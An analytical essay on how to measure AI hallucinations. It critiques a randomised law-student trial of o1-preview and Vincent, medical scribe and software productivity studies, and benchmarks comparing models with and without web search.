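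Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start of a trial. They can become less comparable afterwards if participants drop out, if they do not use their assigned tool, or if what they learn in one condition affects their work in the next.

The number of students differs between accounts of the trial. The registry entry gives 153, with 51 in each group, and the working paper gives 127. Clio, the practice-software company that now owns Vincent, gives 137 for the journal version in *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?* If the researchers assigned 153 students to groups, the working paper's analysis leaves out 26 of them, or 17%. Those students would have produced 52 more documents per arm. At the observed rates, we would expect about two more hallucinations with o1-preview and fewer than one with Vincent. If the journal analysis includes ten more students than the working paper,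 the counts of 3, 4 and 11 may not hold for it, because the additional documents may also contain hallucinations.

A rotation offers some protection against dropouts. A student who leaves before starting removes two documents from every arm, so the arms stay balanced. A student in group A who stops after the fourth assignment has written two documents without AI but only one with each tool. Stopping at the same point produces an extra o1-preview document in group B and an extra Vincent document in group C, so these imbalances cancel out if students in all the groups are equally likely to stop. The rotation does not protect against students skipping an assignment because of its condition. For example, if weaker students gave up on the memo when they had to write it without AI, the remaining unaided memos would come from stronger students and would probably contain fewer errors.

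Compliance means that participants use the tool assigned to them and no other. A researcher can give a student access to o1-preview but cannot easily make the student rely on it. Suppose a fifth of the students with access wrote the document themselves and had hallucinations in 1.5% of their work, while those who used the model had them in 5%. The rate for the whole arm would be 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 1.5%, or 4.3%. Comparing this rate with the control arm's correctly measures the effect of giving people access but understates the effect of using the tool. The researchers should not try to correct this by discarding the students who ignored the tool, because those students may differ from the others in skill or caution.

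Students in the no-AI condition could also have secretly used a chatbot. The four hallucinations in that arm do not prove that any did, because people misquote opinions and misstate facts without AI. An entirely invented case would be more suspicious, so the type of each error could help reviewers judge whether a student had used a chatbot. Researchers could also record students' screens or have them work in a supervised room.

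Spillover is harder to remove because it results from the rotation itself. Students may learn from a tool how to structure a memo, or may check their next assignment more carefully after encountering an invented case. If the students did the assignments in numerical order, all three groups followed the same cycle, from no AI to Vincent to o1-preview and back to no AI, so they always used o1-preview right after Vincent unless it was their first assignment. Vincent's linked sources may have taught them to check citations, which would have lowered the o1-preview count, or its citations may have proved reliable and made them less careful, which would have raised it. The rotation cannot separate these effects from the effect of o1-preview itself. Dividing the same students into six groups, with three following the cycle in reverse, would have balanced the order.

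A later trial suggests that such learning does occur. Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz tested whether AI erodes legal reasoning, in a study described in Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that they randomly assigned about 100 Minnesota law students to conditions in a sequence of four tasks, which included a memo based on a package of legal materials and a set of multiple-choice questions. Students who had used AI early did better later, even after the researchers took it away, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*. In a rotation, this effect would improve the unaided work that follows work with AI and make the tools look less useful than they are.

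This later trial is less informative about fabrication because it used a fixed package. Students with all the relevant authorities in front of them can immediately recognise an invented case, because it is not in the package. But the fixed package makes grading much easier, since a reviewer can check every claim against a known set of documents.

Analysing only the first assignment would avoid spillover, because participants have not yet used any tool in the trial at that point. But in the 2024 trial, this would leave about 42 documents per arm. At a rate of 4.3%, we would expect about two hallucinations with o1-preview, which is too few for a useful comparison between arms.

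### Retrieval, or the rest of the product

In the working paper, the researchers concluded from the counts that retrieval "does indeed reduce hallucinations" (the sentence appears in vLex's announcement). Even with ten times as many students, the trial could not have established this, because Vincent and o1-preview differ in much more than retrieval. According to the registry entry, Vincent ran on GPT-4o, which, unlike o1-preview, is not a reasoning model. Vincent also wrote part of the prompt, supplying ready-made prompts based on the task and the user's uploaded documents, according to the legal technology blog LawSites. The two tools also had different interfaces.

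Any of these differences could have produced the gap. GPT-4o might invent fewer cases than o1-preview when neither has access to documents. The ready-made prompts might have included an instruction to cite only what the model could find. To isolate the effect of retrieval, the researchers would have needed an arm with GPT-4o and the same prompts but without the legal database. An arm with o1-preview and the database would have shown whether retrieval has the same effect on a reasoning model. The earlier trial by Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), in which law students used GPT-4, cannot replace the missing arm because it used a different model and different assignments. According to the registry entry, any comparison between the two trials would be exploratory.

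The comparison still answers the practical question of whether trained students handed in fewer hallucinations with one product or the other in late 2024. Schwarcz defends this approach in Insurance Thought Leadership's *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work*, arguing that what matters is whether lawyers who use AI do better than comparable lawyers who do not. This is a good argument for measuring finished work, because an invented case does not harm a client if the lawyer deletes it before filing. Both tools also improved the quality of most assignments in the trial, so a firm might reasonably accept a small increase in errors that it can catch by other means.

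But because the students checked the drafts, the error rates in their submitted work don't measure how often each tool hallucinated. If students caught 80% of hallucinations with either product, submitted rates of 1.2% and 4.3% would imply that about 6% of Vincent's drafts and 22% of o1-preview's contained one. The same submitted rates could also arise if 20% of both products' drafts contained a hallucination, and students caught 94% of them with Vincent but only 78% with o1-preview. In the second case, retrieval would have made errors easier to find, because Vincent links to its sources, but would not have made the model more accurate.

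vLex's own explanation is partly of the second kind. Its chief strategy officer, Ed Walters, credited Vincent's "transparency safeguards" with protecting users from hallucinated sources. The two explanations have different consequences for a buyer. A firm whose lawyers check every citation would benefit from easier checking, while a litigant who files the draft unread would benefit only if the draft itself contained fewer hallucinations.

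A trial can separate the two by saving everything the tool writes. Reviewers then apply the same procedure to the tool's drafts and the submitted documents, and compare them to see which hallucinations the students removed, missed or added themselves. Hallucinations are more common in the drafts, so reviewing them also gives the researchers a larger count without recruiting more students.

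## Separating speed and quality from errors

An AI tool can make people faster and improve their writing while also adding invented citations. Both tools in the legal trial greatly increased productivity, but the researchers defined productivity in a way that makes these gains poor evidence about fabrication.

### Quality divided by minutes

The legal trial measured productivity as quality divided by the minutes students reported. In the AEA RCT Registry entry, quality is the average of the graders' five scores, one of which is accuracy.

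Accuracy therefore makes up only a fifth of the quality score. If a tool lowers accuracy by 1 point and raises the other four scores by 0.5 each, overall quality rises by (4 × 0.5 − 1)/5, or 0.2 points. A memo built on an invented case could score 1 for accuracy and 7 for each of the other four. Its average of 5.8 would put it above a sound memo that scored 5 throughout.

Hallucinations are also too rare to change the average much. If the 11 hallucinations with o1-preview were in 11 different documents, and each lowered its document's accuracy score by 3 points, mean accuracy across the 254 documents in that arm would fall by 0.13 points and overall quality by 0.03. If average quality was about 5, removing every hallucination would have raised productivity by only half a percent.

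Dividing the quality score by time also rewards haste. The scale starts at 1, so a worthless document that takes 5 minutes scores 0.2 points per minute, while a perfect one that takes an hour scores 0.12.

The result also depends on whose time the researchers count. Suppose a student produces work of quality 5 in 60 minutes without AI, and 5.5 in 40 minutes with it. Productivity rises from 0.083 to 0.138 points per minute, a gain of 65%. If the AI-assisted document then takes another 15 minutes to check, the gain falls to 20%, and if it takes another 26 minutes instead, there is no gain. The students' reported minutes presumably include their own checking, but they exclude the time a supervising lawyer would need to check the work before sending it to a client or a court.

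### Results of the legal trial

The working paper reported separate results for each tool, which LawSites summarises:

| Outcome, compared with no AI | o1-preview | Vincent |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, on four assignments | 10% to 28% higher | 8% to 15% higher |
| Time, on five assignments | 12% to 28% shorter | 14% to 37% shorter |
| Productivity, on five assignments | 34% to 140% higher | 38% to 115% higher |

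Each tool improved quality on four assignments. According to Law360, both improved the memo, the motion to consolidate and the complaint analysis, while only o1-preview improved the persuasive letter and only Vincent improved the client email. Neither improved the nondisclosure agreement. The productivity gains were particularly large for the letter and the complaint analysis.

The improvements were mainly in clarity, organisation and professionalism, although o1-preview also improved the legal analysis on three assignments. Accuracy clearly improved only when students used o1-preview for the complaint analysis, where they worked from a single document that the researchers had given them. Vincent lowered accuracy on one assignment. In *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI* (Needham, 2025), J.J. Prescott, one of the researchers, summed up the findings by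 saying that "by and large you're not any worse off using AI as a tool". That is fair for most of what the graders scored, but a firm worried about false statements would want to know more about the assignment where Vincent lowered accuracy.

The highest productivity figures seem too large given the time and quality figures. Even if Vincent's largest quality gain and largest time saving had come on the same assignment, the productivity gain would be only 83% (1.15 / 0.63), not 115%. The same calculation for o1-preview gives 78%, not 140%. This is probably because the researchers calculated a ratio for each student and then averaged the ratios, which gives the fastest students the most influence.

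Suppose two students each produce work of quality 5 in 60 minutes without AI. With AI, their quality stays the same, but one finishes in 15 minutes and the other takes 75. Their average time falls by 25%, so together they produce 33% more quality per minute. But the average of their individual quality-per-minute ratios rises from 0.083 to 0.2, a gain of 140%. The whole gain comes from the student who took 15 minutes, who may have checked the least.

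In the journal version, Schwarcz and colleagues report a single range of gains for both tools, 50% to 130%. Merging the earlier ranges would have produced 34% to 140%, so either the estimates changed or the researchers changed which ones they reported. A 2025 version of the working paper in Michigan Law's repository already has the new range, so the revision probably came before journal publication. Neither abstract gives a reason, but the journal article's apparently larger sample or a different statistical model could have shifted the estimates.

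### Remembered time and recorded time

Law360 reports that the students thought o1-preview was better for speed and Vincent better for quality, but in the results the largest time savings came with Vincent and the largest quality gains with o1-preview.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which developers misjudged how AI affected their speed. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, recruited 16 developers to work on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. The developers listed the tasks, and the researchers then decided at random whether to allow AI on each one. Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks with AI took 19% longer.

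Self-reported times can be useful, and the 19% figure also rests on them. The developers wrote down how long each task took, and the researchers compared the tasks done with and without AI. When the developers estimated the effect of AI themselves, they had to imagine how long the same work would have taken without it, which is much harder than remembering how long one task took. The researchers also had screen recordings, and labelled in detail 143 hours of them, or 29% of the working time. The law students' reported minutes resemble the developers' times for individual tasks, so they are more credible than the students' impressions of speed. Recordings would still have been useful, because the students knew which tool they were using and may have rounded in its favour.

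Becker and colleagues counted the time developers spent revising their code after a colleague reviewed it, so their measure includes some of the time spent fixing errors. It doesn't include the reviewer's time. They did not use errors as a main outcome. They relied on the projects' strict review, and say that code accepted into these projects rarely contains mistakes. A flaw that the reviewer missed would not affect the result.

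In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) found that tasks took ten of the original developers 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For 47 new developers, the reduction was 4% (15% less to 9% more). METR considers this very weak evidence and thinks the true speedup is probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. Others ran an AI agent on one task while working on another, so they could not easily say how long either had taken.

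Some participants also said that the quality of their code or the amount of testing and documentation differed between the two conditions. If so, the comparison of times does not hold quality constant. In a later survey, METR asked separately about increases in speed and in the value of the work, but warned that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

### Errors that doctors notice

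*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac et al., 2025) measured speed and errors separately in a randomised trial of ambient scribes, programs that record a consultation and draft the doctor's note. The trial assigned 238 doctors to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, to a competitor, Nabla, or to their usual way of writing notes. Over two months, Nabla reduced the time doctors spent writing notes by 9.5% compared with the control group. The reduction with DAX was 1.7%, which is compatible with no effect.

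The researchers measured errors with a survey that asked doctors how often they saw clinically significant inaccuracies. The average answers on a five-point scale were 2.7 for DAX and 2.8 for Nabla, which corresponds to "occasionally". The researchers also recorded one mild adverse event during the trial.

A survey answer of "occasionally" cannot be converted into a hallucination rate. Doctors used the scribes in about 15,000 visits, so the word could mean about 750 notes with serious inaccuracies, if one in 20 had them, or about 75, if one in 200 did. The survey also covers only the errors that doctors noticed. A doctor who signs every draft unread will save the most time and report the fewest errors, so the tool will look better on both measures.

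The review *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* lists omitted details, statements attributed to the wrong person and fabricated content as errors. A doctor may spot an invented symptom but overlook a missing one, because nothing in the note looks wrong. Independent auditors can check the notes without relying on doctors to notice errors, but they have to establish which notes a scribe drafted. Doctors used DAX in 33.5% of their visits and Nabla in 29.5%, so a random sample of notes from either group would mostly contain notes written without a scribe.

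Structured quality scores have the same weakness as the legal trial's average. Consultant360 reports that mean documentation scores ranged from 3.97 to 4.99 out of 5 in a second randomised trial, by Afshar and colleagues, and concludes that scribes may reduce exhaustion without compromising accuracy. But a mean of 4.99 is possible even if one note in 400 gets the lowest score, 1, and that note could contain an invented drug dose.

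### Merged and reverted code

Software companies have a more objective record of what happens to each piece of work. A developer submits a change as a pull request, and colleagues can review it before merging it into the product. If the change causes problems, someone may later revert (undo) it.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year. Pull requests per active developer rose from an average of 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Developers chose when to start using AI, so the study was not randomised. After allowing for company-wide trends, the researchers attribute an increase of about 46% to AI.

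The error measures changed little. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell gradually from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts fell slightly. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they cannot rule out some loss of quality.

The merge rate is weak evidence because human review became less common. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. A lenient reviewer will merge bad code as readily as good code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found a similar lack of review outside the company. In the open-source projects it covered, most pull requests by people working with AI closed without an explicit review.

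Reverts come after the merge, so they are more informative, but they only capture errors that someone notices, traces to a particular change and fixes by undoing it. Many developers would write a new fix instead. Bug-fix requests per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests, but He and colleagues could not tell whether the additional fixes were for old bugs or for new ones in AI-written code. Reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold, so they fell as a share of pull requests, but customers still had more faulty changes to encounter.

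*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites less reassuring figures from the software analytics company Faros AI, which cover 22,000 developers. Review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than individual output. These figures come from a vendor, not a randomised trial, but they could be right even if the revert rate at He and colleagues' company is typical, because a team can resolve an incident without reverting code.

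None of these measures isolates hallucinations. If a model invents the name of a function, the program will usually fail when the developer runs it, and the developer will fix the error before submitting the code. An invented claim in the documentation won't stop the program from running, so developers may never revert the change.

### Reporting each outcome

A trial can avoid these problems by reporting drafting time, verification time, quality, and errors before and after review as separate outcomes. The table gives invented results for a law firm that tests a tool on legal memos:

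| Outcome | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes to draft each memo | 50 | 20 |
| Minutes to verify each memo | 10 | 25 |
| Mean quality, from 1 to 7 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| Fabricated citations per 100 memos, before review | 2 | 20 |
| Fabricated citations per 100 memos, after review | 1 | 2 |

The ratio of quality to total time is 47% higher with AI, but this figure leaves out most of what the firm needs to know. The lawyers caught 90% of the fabricated citations in the AI-assisted memos and half of those in the others, yet the AI-assisted memos still contained twice as many when submitted. The tool's benefit also depends on the 25 minutes of checking. A firm that adopted the faster drafting without the checking would submit up to 20 fabricated citations per 100 memos.

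Besides saving and grading the drafts, researchers need to record when the person starts checking. In practice people check while they write, so screen recordings can help separate writing time from checking time. When someone runs several agents at once, researchers should record how many minutes of attention each task received and, separately, how long it took to finish. Accuracy should have its own quality score, so that better prose cannot offset false statements.

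Verification time does not show whether the verification worked. The University of Warwick describes an assessed exercise in which students evaluated AI-generated answers, and only 20% identified the hallucinations. If lawyers had a 20% chance of noticing each fabricated citation, 16 of the 20 in the example would remain on average. Revision can also make a document worse. In the later trial of law students by Schwarcz and colleagues, stronger writers sometimes did worse after revising with AI. The American Arbitration Association links this to fatigue, time pressure and too much deference to the tool.

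### Weighing a rare severe error

The firm in the example still has to decide whether the time saved is worth the additional errors. For every 100 memos, the tool saves 25 hours (15 minutes per memo) and adds one fabricated citation. If an hour of a lawyer's time is worth $200, the tool pays for itself only if a fabricated citation costs less than $5,000 on average, ignoring the improvement in quality. The penalty in Mata v. Avianca was also $5,000. Courts do not catch every invented case, which lowers the average cost, but when they do, the harm can include a lost argument and a lost client as well as the penalty.

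Some would object to weighing such errors against time saved, particularly in medicine. The person who saves the time is often not the one who suffers from the mistake, so averaging over both can justify harming a patient to save a doctor some typing. Evaluators can instead set a maximum rate of severe errors and compare speed only among the tools that don't exceed it. This protects patients and clients better, but someone still has to choose the maximum, and setting it above zero means accepting some harm in return for some benefit.

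Combining errors into one weighted score raises a similar difficulty. Suppose one tool makes 30 minor errors and no severe ones in 100 documents, while another makes 5 minor errors and 1 severe one. The second tool is better if a severe error counts as fewer than 25 minor ones, and worse if it counts as more. Researchers should therefore publish the number of errors at each level of severity, so that a hospital and a marketing department can apply different weights.

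These calculations also need to allow for chance. The legal trial found slightly fewer hallucinations with Vincent than without AI, but its data are also compatible with Vincent adding up to about two hallucinations per 100 documents. If a tool saved 25 hours per 100 documents and added two errors instead of one, it would save money only if each error cost less than $2,500.

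## Comparing systems with and without retrieval

The legal drafting trial could not show whether retrieval reduces hallucinations, because Vincent and o1-preview differed in too many other ways. A cleaner test is to give one model the same questions with and without a search tool. Search usually helps in such tests, but it gets rid of invented sources more reliably than false claims about real ones, and it can lead a model to answer questions it should have declined.

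### From query to citation

A model with a search tool first writes a query. A search engine returns a list of results, and the model or the software around it chooses which ones to open. The model then reads the text, writes an answer and attaches citations.

A mistake in the user's question can lead to a false answer. Magesh and colleagues asked legal research tools a question based on the false premise that Justice Ginsburg had not joined the Supreme Court's decision on same-sex marriage. Ask Practical Law AI did not correct the mistake and added more false information about the case. If the search finds nothing relevant, the model must rely on its training alone and may invent an answer. If the model selects a document on the right topic but with different details, its answer can be faithful to that document and still be wrong.

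When reading, a model can attach a fact to the wrong person or drop a qualifier, for example by describing a proposed law as enacted. When writing, it can follow what it learned in training instead of what it has just read. It can also cite a source for something the source does not contain. For example, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research relied on a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that does not exist.

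Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, estimated how often the different steps fail. They asked six commercial chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC News articles, and three AI models then classified the 1,497 errors. Their eight categories correspond roughly to these steps:

| Step | Failure | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
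| Query and search | The chatbot finds little or nothing relevant | 38.8% |
| Selection | It uses a source on the same topic with different details | 32.7% |
| Reading | It misreads the text or confuses people, dates or qualifiers | 11.1% |
| Writing | Its own reasoning or prior beliefs override the evidence | 8.2% |
| Formatting | It has the right information but gives no scorable answer | 9.2% |

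The second row includes a question based on a BBC Hindi article, which reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors. English-language sources put the figure at 10% to 12%, and a chatbot based its answer on those. Suzgun and colleagues do not consider such an answer a hallucination in the usual sense, because the chatbot found the figure in a real source. A grader would pass the answer if they checked it against the chatbot's source, but not if they checked it against the BBC article.

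The shares are rough, since all three classifiers agreed on only 54.5% of the errors. They also depend on the type of question. Each question asked for one detail from a news story, so a chatbot that found the right story could usually copy the answer. When questions are harder, models fail much more often to get the right answer from the documents they read. For *SEALQA*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) wrote 254 questions for which a web search returns conflicting or unhelpful results. Even with only documents that supported the right answer, GPT-4.1 answered just 48% of the questions correctly, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 answered 49%.

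### Switching search on

Both arms of a matched comparison need the same instructions and reasoning setting. They should also run at about the same time, because companies can update a model or its search engine without changing the product's name.

With documents to draw on, a model may write more, make more specific claims and attempt questions it would otherwise have declined. Suppose that without retrieval a model answers 60 of 100 questions and gets 24 of them wrong, while with retrieval it answers 90 and gets 27 wrong. Its error rate per question attempted falls from 40% to 30%, but its error rate per question asked rises from 24% to 27%. It also gives 63 correct answers instead of 36.

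Search causes these changes, so they are part of its effect and not confounds. A researcher measuring the full effect of search should not adjust for them, and should report the number of answers and claims in each arm. To compare the reliability of individual claims, the researcher can check the same number from each answer. This stops the longest answers from dominating the result, but the kinds of claims may still differ between the arms.

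### HalluHard

Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) sampled claims this way in *HalluHard*. Their benchmark has 950 opening questions, 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. To save money, they ran only 100 questions from each of the first three fields, but all 200 on programming. A second AI model then wrote two follow-up questions, so each conversation had three turns. Every question included an instruction to cite a source for each factual claim.

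In the first three fields, the grading system extracts the claims that have citations and checks up to five from each answer. An AI model runs up to five rounds of searches per claim. It can open web pages and PDFs, whereas many older graders see only the snippets on a results page, and it bases its decision on up to about 1,500 words of the most relevant passages. A claim counts as a hallucination if the reference is wrong or the source does not fully support it. Programming answers rarely cite anything, so the grader reads each answer in full and flags those that rely on a package or function that does not exist.

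Fan and colleagues tested two models both with and without web search, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Thinking:

| Hallucination rate | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research papers | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
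| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved Opus's average hallucination rate and cut GPT-5.2 Thinking's by more than a quarter. These averages mix two units, since the programming figures are per answer and the others per claim. With search, Opus's rate on programming and GPT-5.2 Thinking's rate on law both rose by two or three points, though chance could explain rises that small. Both models came out in late 2025, so the rates do not describe the leading models of late 2026.

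Fan and colleagues also reported reference failures and content failures separately for the research questions. With search, Opus's reference failures fell from 38.6% of claims to 7.0%, and its content failures from 83.9% to 29.5%. For GPT-5.2 Thinking, reference failures fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, and content failures from 73.8% to 51.6%. The two types overlap almost completely, because a paper that does not exist cannot support anything. Subtracting the reference failures from the overall rate leaves the claims that cite a real source which does not support them:

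| Share of claims on research questions | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong reference | 38.6% | 7.0% | 28.1% | 6.4% |
| Correct reference, unsupported claim | 45.4% | 22.6% | 47.2% | 46.2% |
| No failure | 16.0% | 70.4% | 24.7% | 47.4% |

For GPT-5.2 Thinking, nearly all of the improvement came from better references. Misgrounded claims made up 47% of the total without search and 46% with it. Search reduced the share of correct references with misgrounded claims from 66% to 49%, but the model also gave many more correct references, so the number of misgrounded claims hardly changed.

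Fan and colleagues offer two explanations for the remaining content failures. First, many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results, so a model could find a paper's title and abstract but not the details it went on to describe. Second, the models used different sources, with Opus citing more encyclopaedic pages and GPT-5.2 Thinking finding more research papers. Opus's lower rate may therefore be due as much to easier sources as to more careful reading.

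The instruction to cite everything probably makes search look more useful than it would be in ordinary conversation, where a model without search could leave out a citation instead of giving one from memory. The grader is also told to reject a legal citation if any part of it is wrong, including the year or page number, and its instructions for research papers are similar. A model with search can copy these details from the results, while a model without search may cite a real paper with the wrong year, so the 38.6% can include real papers as well as invented ones.

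Two postgraduates checked the grader on about 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. The grader matched their joint verdict on 97% of references but only 88% of content decisions, so the content figures are less certain. Fan and colleagues reported no human check for law or medicine.

### Later turns in a conversation

In law, research and medicine, hallucinations became more common as the conversations went on. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own mistakes, because each new answer takes the earlier ones as input. But exact repetition accounts for little of the increase. On the research questions, GPT-5.2 without reasoning gave 166 incorrect references in the first turn and repeated 34 of them later (20%). Opus repeated 10 of 256 (4%).

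The later questions may have been harder. In programming, where the hallucination rate fell over the conversation, Fan and colleagues suggest that the questions narrowed from building a program to fixing one function. If follow-up questions in law became more specific, they may have required more obscure cases. Only the opening questions were the same with and without search, because the second model wrote each follow-up in response to the previous answer.

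A researcher can separate these explanations by fixing the last question and changing the conversation before it. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues did this with GPT-4o-mini in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), using conversations of up to nine turns. The model was less likely to decline an unanswerable final question after a series of answerable questions, and about as likely or slightly more likely to decline it after a series of unanswerable ones. Earlier turns can therefore change the answer to the same question, although Xie and colleagues measured abstention, not false citations.

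### Legal research products

Law firms and outside researchers usually cannot switch off retrieval in a commercial product, so Magesh and colleagues compared complete products in a preregistered test in 2024. They used more than 200 legal questions and checked the answers by hand.

In the test, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research hallucinated on 33% of the questions, and Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI on about 17% each. All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without retrieval, but more often than the companies' claims had suggested. In February 2024 an executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw and Practical Law, said that retrieval "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero" in Westlaw's tool. LexisNexis promised accurate answers grounded in a "closed universe of authoritative content".

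Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI both hallucinated on 17% of the questions, but Lexis+ AI was far more useful. It answered 65% of the questions accurately, which leaves about 18% with incomplete answers, meaning that it refused, missed the point or gave no source. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60%. Excluding incomplete answers, about 21% of Lexis+ AI's answers contained a hallucination, compared with more than 40% of Ask Practical Law AI's.

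All three products retrieve documents, yet Westlaw hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other two, so differences other than retrieval could also account for much of the products' advantage over GPT-4. An earlier study, which Magesh and colleagues cite, found that general-purpose models hallucinated on 58% to 82% of legal queries. Comparing that range with the three products' 17% to 33% would make retrieval look even more effective, but the two studies also used different questions.

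Magesh and colleagues designed the questions to expose weaknesses, so the rates do not measure how often the tools fail in a firm's everyday work. The products have also had more than two years to change. HalluHard took 200 of its legal questions from this test. Its rates of 33% and 36% with web search do not show that newer models are worse than the 2024 products, because HalluHard calculates rates per claim over three turns and has much stricter rules for citations.

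### Questions without an answer

Search can raise the number of false answers to unanswerable questions. Xie and colleagues tested nine models on nearly 1,200 questions, about half of them unanswerable. Some of these asked about the future ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"), some had a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?"), and others left out necessary information ("What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state). Each model answered with and without search. When searching, all nine used the same copy of Wikipedia and the same search system, and could search up to ten times per question.

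Search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the models correctly declined fewer of the unanswerable ones (47.7%, down from 54.7%). The 54.7% figure seems slightly too high, because the nine results in the paper's table average 53.6%. Xie and colleagues describe the changes as a 24.0% improvement and a 12.8% decline, which are relative changes.

Most of the decline came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose correct abstentions fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. Without it, the average falls by only 2.5 points, from 52.7% to 50.2%, and one model, Kimi-K2, improved slightly. The AI grader agreed with human annotators on 84% of the decisions they checked, so a change this small is weak evidence of harm in the larger models.

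Even with Hermes3-3B included, most users would benefit from search. If failing to decline an unanswerable question is as bad as failing to answer an answerable one, search does more harm than good only when more than about 69% of the questions are unanswerable. The threshold is lower if a false answer is worse than no answer. Some failures to decline are not hallucinations. For example, a model that says the capital of Georgia is Tbilisi has guessed that the user meant the country rather than the US state, but its statement is true of the country.

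The documents that the search returns seem to affect whether models decline to answer. When all the relevant documents appeared to support an answer, the models declined only 16% to 20% of the unanswerable questions. When all of them indicated that there was no answer, the models declined 89% to 99%. This comparison was not randomised, and a question that many documents describe as unsolved is also easier to recognise as unanswerable. Xie and colleagues then added ten artificial documents for each question indicating that it had no answer, which raised correct abstentions only from 50.2% to 53.8%. They suggest that the new documents may have ranked too low in the search results.

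When Xie and colleagues told six of the models that declining was acceptable, correct abstentions rose from 50.2% to 60.2%, a larger change than the average loss from search. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by 1.5 points. A comparison with only one set of instructions may therefore measure how search interacts with that wording, so researchers should repeat it with explicit permission to abstain.

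More searching does not solve the problem of hallucination. When Xie and colleagues let OpenAI's o4-mini take up to 19 search turns, its accuracy on answerable questions stopped improving at about seven turns, but it declined to answer fewer and fewer of the unanswerable ones as it searched more. OpenAI's deep research agent, which searches far more, continued this pattern.

### Conflicting results

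Pham and colleagues studied questions that have an answer but produce poor search results. On their 254 hard questions, search raised GPT-5's accuracy from 37.8% to 63.8% but lowered DeepSeek-R1's from 22.4% to 11.0%. Another table in the same paper gives a smaller fall for DeepSeek-R1, from 19.3% to 15.4%.

The two models received search results differently. GPT-5 used ChatGPT's built-in search, whereas Pham and colleagues pasted Google results into DeepSeek-R1's prompt. When they tried both methods on GPT-4.1, its accuracy rose from 15.0% to 20.5% with built-in search but fell slightly to 14.6% with pasted results. Whether search helps can therefore depend on how a model receives its documents, so "with retrieval" does not fully describe an arm.

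Search reduced DeepSeek-R1's accuracy most on questions that it could already answer. Its accuracy fell from 32.9% to 15.2% on questions about facts that never change, but rose from zero to 5.4% on questions about 2025. Pham and colleagues conclude that the model is vulnerable to noisy search results. With search, it answered 9.1% of the questions correctly when the results were uniformly unhelpful and 12.5% when they conflicted.

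These figures measure accuracy, so they do not show how much hallucination increased. DeepSeek-R1 declined questions more often than OpenAI's models did, so part of its drop in accuracy may have come from refusals. GPT-5's gain is also uncertain because Pham and colleagues tested it after publishing the questions, and a model with web access might have found the answers online.

### Same-day news

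Search should help most on questions about today's news, because the model cannot have learned the answers in training. Suzgun and colleagues tested models on such questions from 9 to 22 February 2026, in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Accuracy with search ranged from 69.0% for GPT-4o mini to 95.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. When they switched search off for the English questions, accuracy fell by 31 to 46 points, to between 51% and 61%. The models still scored well above the 20% expected from random guessing because their training had covered the background to many stories.

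Multiple choice makes the task easier, and it cannot reveal false details a chatbot would have added in its own words. In a separate one-day check in April, accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 71% when the chatbots had to answer without options, though neither figure is a hallucination rate.

In Hindi, average accuracy was 79.3%, compared with 88.9% to 91.3% in the other languages. Search also helped less, adding only 15 points to GPT-5's score. Suzgun and colleagues believe that the search systems favoured English sources, as with the merchant sailors. English Wikipedia was the most frequently cited site for Hindi questions, though with only 3.1% of the citations. But the researchers sent all the questions from servers in the United States, which may have brought up more English pages. Sending the same questions from India would show how much the location contributed. The BBC's Hindi service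 also covers more local news, transport and education, topics on which the chatbots did worse in every language.

Systems sometimes cited a source and still answered incorrectly. GPT-5 gave at least one citation in 97.8% of its responses and answered 85.0% of the questions correctly. Gemini 3 Pro gave citations less often, in 84.7% of its responses, but answered 93.7% of the questions correctly.

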